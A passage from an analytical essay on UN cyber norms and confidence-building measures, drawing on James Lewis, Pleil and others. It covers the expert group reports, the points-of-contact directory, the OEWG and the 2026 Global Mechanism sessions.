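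Much of the later evidence consists of accusations. Ukraine, Poland, the United States, China and Russia are among the states that cited cyber operations in armed conflicts as breaches of the norms. Governments in both camps evidently find the norms useful for judging their rivals, which is one of the purposes the experts gave them in 2015. Their accusations are little evidence of whether they apply the norms to themselves. At the Global Mechanism's July 2026 session, according to UNIDIR, delegations said that state operations were increasingly hard to distinguish from those of criminal groups and politically motivated hackers, and that states used proxies so that they could deny involvement. State B in the example would fit that description. Pavlova and Painter conclude that states escape accountability for the vast majority of harmful cyber operations.

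There is some evidence of restraint. In the handbook, Lewis calls cyberattacks that disrupt critical services or degrade weapons "exceptionally infrequent", unlike espionage and crime, which are constant. But he attributes the leading cyber powers' restraint to fear of escalation, which would exist without any norms.

Lewis wants states that break norms to face consequences. In 2020 he argued that states had little incentive to change without them, and he wanted governments to define appropriate responses. In a harsher 2026 chapter, he writes that Western governments have relied on largely symbolic measures such as targeted sanctions, and that the effect of protests and sanctions has "declined to the vanishing point". He largely blames the victims' unwillingness to hold attackers accountable. He calls for a political framework for collective action, but still does not say which measures would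 work better. He also thinks it inappropriate for governments to demand the standard of evidence that a court would require.

Punishment can also make a conflict worse. If A's evidence was wrong and it damaged B's infrastructure in response to the power cut, it would have attacked an innocent state. Even if the evidence was sound, B might see itself as the victim, since it had not carried out the original attack. Lewis accepted in 2020 that consequences could increase instability in the short term, but believed that failing to act would be more destabilising in the long term. He gave no evidence for this, and a lower standard of proof would make mistakes more likely. Collective action might reduce the danger, because A would first have to convince other governments that B was responsible.

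Governments have not agreed on how to establish responsibility either. In the 2021–25 talks, China, Cuba and Pakistan proposed an impartial international body for attribution, while others insisted that each state must decide for itself. The OEWG's final report does not record the discussion.

### Guidance, a checklist and proposals for new norms

The expert group of 2019–21 kept the wording of the norms and added an explanation of each. On norm (c), for example, it wrote that a state which learns of a wrongful cyber operation from its territory should take reasonable steps to deal with it, but is not expected to monitor everything on its networks. A state under attack could therefore notify the state the attack came from, which could then no longer claim not to know about it. The General Assembly welcomed the report, and diplomats now call these explanations "guidance on implementation".

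"Norms are not 'implemented,'" Lewis said in 2020. "They are observed." A government can pass suitable laws and set up agencies while its intelligence services continue to attack other countries. Russia gave the OEWG a review of how its national legislation complied with the norms, although the United States and its allies blame Russia for NotPetya.

States nevertheless spent much of the 2021–25 talks on a checklist of practical actions for each norm. They asked the chair for a draft in 2023 and annexed it to their progress report in 2024, but in 2025 they agreed only to keep discussing it in the Global Mechanism and aim to finalise it there. Pavlova and Painter say that Russia and a few partners blocked it. The opposition was somewhat broader. Kastelic lists Cuba and Iran as opponents and also records reservations from Egypt and the United States. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations,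 which in 2018 became the first regional group to subscribe to the eleven norms in principle, has produced its own checklist.

The 2015 experts had left room for additional norms. States proposed many, including some on artificial intelligence from Bangladesh and South Africa, but none won consensus. Most Western governments wanted states to observe the existing norms first, while Russia, Cuba and Iran wanted new commitments. In 2022 the OEWG recorded that states could do both in parallel, a position that Brazil, China, Egypt and Singapore also supported. States made more than 800 statements on norms, but most governments had hardly changed their positions when the talks ended in July 2025. The Global Mechanism took up the subject on 21 July 2026.

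Some researchers now treat the cyber norms as a possible model for military AI. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a UNIDIR study, examines lessons from the cyber talks for future discussions of military AI, including lessons on accountability and confidence building. Lewis, in the volume by Salvi and colleagues, thinks that interest in AI norms partly reflects the earlier successes of cyber diplomacy, but warns that no precedent fits a new technology perfectly. He notes that the Geneva Conventions grew out of experience of real wars, and that powerful states are less willing to bind themselves over hypothetical harms. Diplomats who borrow from the cyber norms would also have to decide what happens when a state breaks a norm, which the 2015 experts did not do.

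## Confidence-building measures and a permanent forum for talks

Governments conduct most of their cyber operations in secret, so a government that promises to observe the norms will find it hard to convince others that it is doing so. The expert groups therefore also recommended confidence-building measures (CBMs). In his 2020 remarks for CSIS, Lewis sorted them into three kinds. Transparency means exchanging information on policies, doctrine and strategies. Communication includes agreeing to consult one another when an incident raises tension. Restraint means avoiding activities that others might find destabilising.

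Norms set out how a state should behave, and confidence-building measures give other states what Lewis calls "evidence that norms are being observed". A promise of restraint, such as not attacking another country's emergency response teams, can serve as either.

### Spying that looks like preparation for attack

Suppose a government finds foreign software in the network that runs its railways and traces it to a rival's intelligence service. The intruders may only want information, or they may be preparing to stop the trains on the first day of a war. Lewis wrote in 2011 that "only a fine line" separates an intrusion for espionage from one meant to do damage. States do sometimes plant offensive tools in an adversary's systems well before any open conflict, as Pleil (2025) notes in *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*. A government that assumes the worst might retaliate against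 what was only espionage.

Each kind of CBM could help a little. If the rival had published its military doctrine, the victim could judge whether an attack on railways would fit it. If the two states had agreed to stay out of each other's railway controls, the intrusion would be a clear breach whatever its purpose. If the victim knew whom to call, it could ask for an explanation or for the intruders to leave, without accusing anyone in public. The rival could lie, but it could also withdraw quietly, and the call would at least give both sides some time.

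The danger is plausible, but Pleil notes that no "false flag" operation, in which an attacker poses as someone else, has yet caused a conflict to escalate.

### Lewis's case for starting with CBMs

In his 2011 article, Lewis argued that governments should work on CBMs first. He thought that competing states distrusted one another too much to move straight to global norms, and that their differences over values would keep any initial set of norms small. He wrote that CBMs "require agreement on process rather than on values". For example, two governments that disagree about censorship can still exchange telephone numbers.

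Lewis admitted that the measures under discussion were "relatively weak". At a conference in Berlin in December 2011, the leading candidates were more openness about doctrine, better crisis management, closer police cooperation and a shared understanding of how the law of armed conflict applies to cyberattacks. The last is hardly a matter of process, and in the same article Lewis advised the next expert group not to try to settle it. He also warned that the secrecy cyber operations had inherited from signals intelligence (the interception of communications) would slow any exchange of information.

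Cold War CBMs included a hotline between Moscow and Washington, and they also let governments inspect each other's territory and observe each other's exercises. Software is much harder to inspect than tanks, and Pleil adds that a state that opened its systems to inspectors would risk exposing its own vulnerabilities. Budgets reveal little, because defenders and attackers use many of the same tools. States have therefore adopted cyber CBMs without any system of verification, so measures meant to create trust already rely on each state believing much of what the others disclose.

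### The lists of 2013 and 2015

The 2010 experts had given CBMs a single recommendation, which included exchanging national views on the use of ICTs in conflict. In paragraph 26 of their report to the United Nations, the 2013 group expanded this into six voluntary measures:

- (a) exchange views and information on national strategies, policies, organisations and decision-making;
- (b) create frameworks for consultation, with workshops and exercises on how incidents might develop;
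- (c) share more information about incidents, and consider exchanging national points of contact for use in a crisis;
- (d) have national computer emergency response teams communicate with one another;
- (e) cooperate on incidents that could affect critical infrastructure, especially industrial control systems;
- (f) improve police cooperation, to reduce incidents that others could mistake for hostile acts by a state.

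The 2015 group gave more specific advice on contacts. In paragraph 16 of its report, it recommended that states name contacts at both policy and technical levels and compile a directory of them. It also suggested that states say which kinds of infrastructure they consider critical. If a state listed its railways, for example, a rival could hardly claim not to have known that an attack on them would count as serious. States might also grade incidents by scale and seriousness, so that an official receiving a warning would know how serious the incident was. Paragraph 17 added other steps, such as exchanging incident response staff and helping with one another's investigations.

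The measures on both lists cover transparency, communication and practical cooperation. Neither list includes restraint measures, which Pleil describes as the hardest type to negotiate in traditional arms diplomacy. The experts also dropped the 2010 wording about the use of ICTs in conflict and did not mention military doctrine by name. A state could follow every item on both lists and still disclose almost nothing about how its armed forces would use cyberattacks.

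### What states have carried out

Regional organisations put the idea into practice before the UN did. Pleil, whose study for the think tank interface compares six organisations, gives these figures for the four largest efforts:

| Organisation | Cyber CBMs | Contacts named |
|---|---|---|
| Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) | 16, adopted in 2013 and 2016 | All participating states but one, up from about 60 per cent in 2015 |
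| Organization of American States (OAS) | 11 | 84 policy contacts by 2025, of whom 22 work in foreign ministries |
| ASEAN Regional Forum, which includes China, Russia and the United States | A work plan instead of a formal list | 20 states by 2024, out of 27 participants |
| United Nations | 8, agreed between 2022 and 2024 | About 120 states by mid-2025, with roughly 300 contacts |

The UN directory opened in May 2024, nine years after the experts had recommended one. To use it, an official calls or emails a counterpart, describes the incident, asks for information and says how urgent the matter is. The counterpart either answers or estimates when an answer will come. The directory holds only contact details, and the two states choose their own channel for anything sensitive. OAS members have agreed that such a call is not an accusation, which matters because attackers often route their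 operations through third countries.

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) tests the directory twice a year by messaging every contact and asking them to confirm receipt within 48 hours. In 2024, between 60 and 70 per cent confirmed in time. At that rate, about a third of the contacts might not respond within two days in a real emergency. The OSCE has tested its network since 2016 and allows only 24 hours for a simple check.

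States have used the regional networks to deal with real incidents. The Czech Republic warned other OSCE members about malicious activity against hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. Kazakhstan asked another state for information during an incident. Germany began to share more information on major incidents in May 2022 because of rising tension in the region, and in 2023 it reported an attack on a company that runs computer systems for German towns. In the Americas, a ransomware campaign by the Conti group in 2022 led governments to rely more on their contacts.

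Other measures have produced less. The 2010 expert group had wanted common terms and definitions, and the OSCE's members set out in 2013 to agree on a glossary. Serbia collected more than 2,000 terms from national documents, but the members then gave up on common definitions. The definitions reflected political differences that a glossary could not remove.

### Whether the measures create trust

In 2020 Lewis said that the distrust that had ruled out a binding agreement in 2010 had not eased globally, despite the 2015 report and the regional work. He also dismissed a proposal for a UN repository of regional CBMs, saying it "will not fundamentally increase confidence".

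Lewis praised the regional organisations and wanted a way to extend their progress worldwide that was "more than a repository". He was probably right about the repository. Diplomats could use it to look up what other regions have agreed, but it would not help a government that has just found an intruder in its railway network. A directory of working contacts is more useful, and Lewis's objection does not apply to it. Pleil cites Szilvia Tóth, who wrote the chapter on regional organisations in the handbook that Lewis co-edited, as one of those who regard a network of contacts as the most critical CBM. Pleil's source is a 2023 episode of a podcast by Lewis and Christopher Painter.

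The examples of use show officials passing on warnings and asking for help, often about attacks that threatened several countries at once. None shows a government asking a rival about an operation it suspected the rival of carrying out. Germany and Switzerland developed an OSCE procedure for that situation, which lets a state with limited evidence consult the suspected state in private. Members rehearsed it in 2024 and 2025, but by late 2025 none had used it in a real case.

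Proving that the measures prevent conflict would be hard, since nobody can count the crises they may have averted. Pleil argues that they are valuable partly because they keep governments in contact when relations are bad. Germany's decision to share more after the invasion of Ukraine fits that view, though it is evidence of communication rather than trust. Contacts and drills are worth having because they require few resources and could prevent a mistake, even between governments that still distrust each other.

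### From expert groups to open talks

The 2013 and 2015 reports also recommend, among the CBMs, "regular institutional dialogue with broad participation" under the UN (paragraphs 29 and 18, respectively). A group of twenty governments meeting in private could hardly provide such a dialogue itself.

Lewis regarded the GGE as an unsatisfactory substitute for negotiation. In his 2017 essay for CSIS, he wrote that many participants had asked in 2015 whether the format had reached the end of its useful life, and that states held another round in 2016–17 partly because they could not agree on a replacement. He saw drawbacks in the alternatives too. The Conference on Disarmament, the UN's standing body for arms negotiations in Geneva, had not agreed on any major issue in decades. A new open-ended group would be more inclusive, but critics feared that governments wanting to control online content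 would capture it. Lewis thought a mature process would have a plenary, working groups and separate baskets of issues, but he doubted that states would spend the time and money on it.

After the 2016–17 group failed, the General Assembly decided in 2018 to create a new GGE and the first OEWG. Lewis welcomed the OEWG as a place where all member states could talk regularly, and suggested in 2020 that the UN might continue it in some form. But he also called it a "difficult venue for interactive or deep discussion of complex issues" and wanted a further expert group alongside it, because sustained private talks make compromise more likely.

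The GGE that finished in 2021 met in private and went further than the OEWG on the law of armed conflict, as Lewis would have expected. But the 2016–17 GGE also met in private, and it failed to agree on a report. The second OEWG held 11 formal sessions between 2021 and 2025 and adopted three annual reports and a final report, all by consensus. Its clearest achievements were the eight CBMs and the directory, while governments made little progress on law and norms.

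This is good evidence for Lewis's claim that agreement on process is easier, but weaker evidence for his advice on the order of work. In 2013 the experts agreed that international law applies to cyberspace, and in 2015 they agreed on eleven norms, long before the UN had a working CBM of its own. Apparently states did not need to trust one another before agreeing on general principles. They found it harder to agree on what those principles require in practice.

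Some diplomats describe the OEWG itself as a confidence-building measure because it kept rivals talking, including during the war in Ukraine. Pleil, citing Lewis's handbook chapter, reports the criticism that these exchanges are often superficial.

### The Global Mechanism

The General Assembly endorsed the OEWG's final report and with it a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027* describes a structure of annual plenaries, two thematic groups and a review conference every five years. Lewis had outlined a process close to this one in 2017, but he thought states were unwilling to pay for it.

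The first meeting, in March 2026, closed without agreement even on an agenda, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. The chair, Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador, then consulted governments informally, and they adopted the agenda without objection when the first substantive plenary opened on 20 July. López also confirmed Australia and Egypt as leaders of one thematic group, and Malaysia and the Netherlands as leaders of the other. UNIDIR records that Nicaragua and Venezuela were among those who wanted all members to elect the leaders or approve them by consensus.

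The plenary discussed CBMs on 22 and 23 July. The United Nations transcript shows that López still had 22 speakers waiting on the second morning, which helps show why Lewis thought an open group was poorly suited to bargaining. Governments that agree on little else supported the contacts directory. Russia wanted to improve it and proposed UN cyber exercises for developing countries, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* reports that the European Union saw the directory as most useful where states have no bilateral or regional contacts, and did not want it to replace existing ones. Vanuatu worried about coherence, since the new UN cybercrime convention has its own round-the-clock network and national response teams already have theirs.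 A small administration may have to staff all of these with the same few people.

The main objection to the new forum is that it works by consensus, so any of the UN's 193 members can block a decision. In a GGE, only 15 to 25 governments had that power. Global Partners Digital (2026), a human rights organisation, warned before the July session that the forum could become "another arena for geopolitical stalemate". EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* also says that a permanent body inherits earlier disagreements as well as agreements.

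The UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs was more hopeful. In the UN's transcript of the July opening, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, she called ICT security one of the areas in her charge where states had "regularly sought and found consensus solutions". That is true of the annual reports and the directory, but states often reached consensus by leaving out what divided them. Majority voting would produce bolder texts, though the outvoted governments might well include the leading cyber powers, whose conduct matters most. A veto does less damage in a permanent forum than it did in a GGE, because a blocked proposal can come back the following year. But a permanent forum also lacks the deadline that sometimes pushed the experts to compromise in their final week.

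The thematic groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA. López has set up a pool of experts and circulated questions in advance, which may allow more of the detailed discussion that Lewis found lacking in the OEWG.
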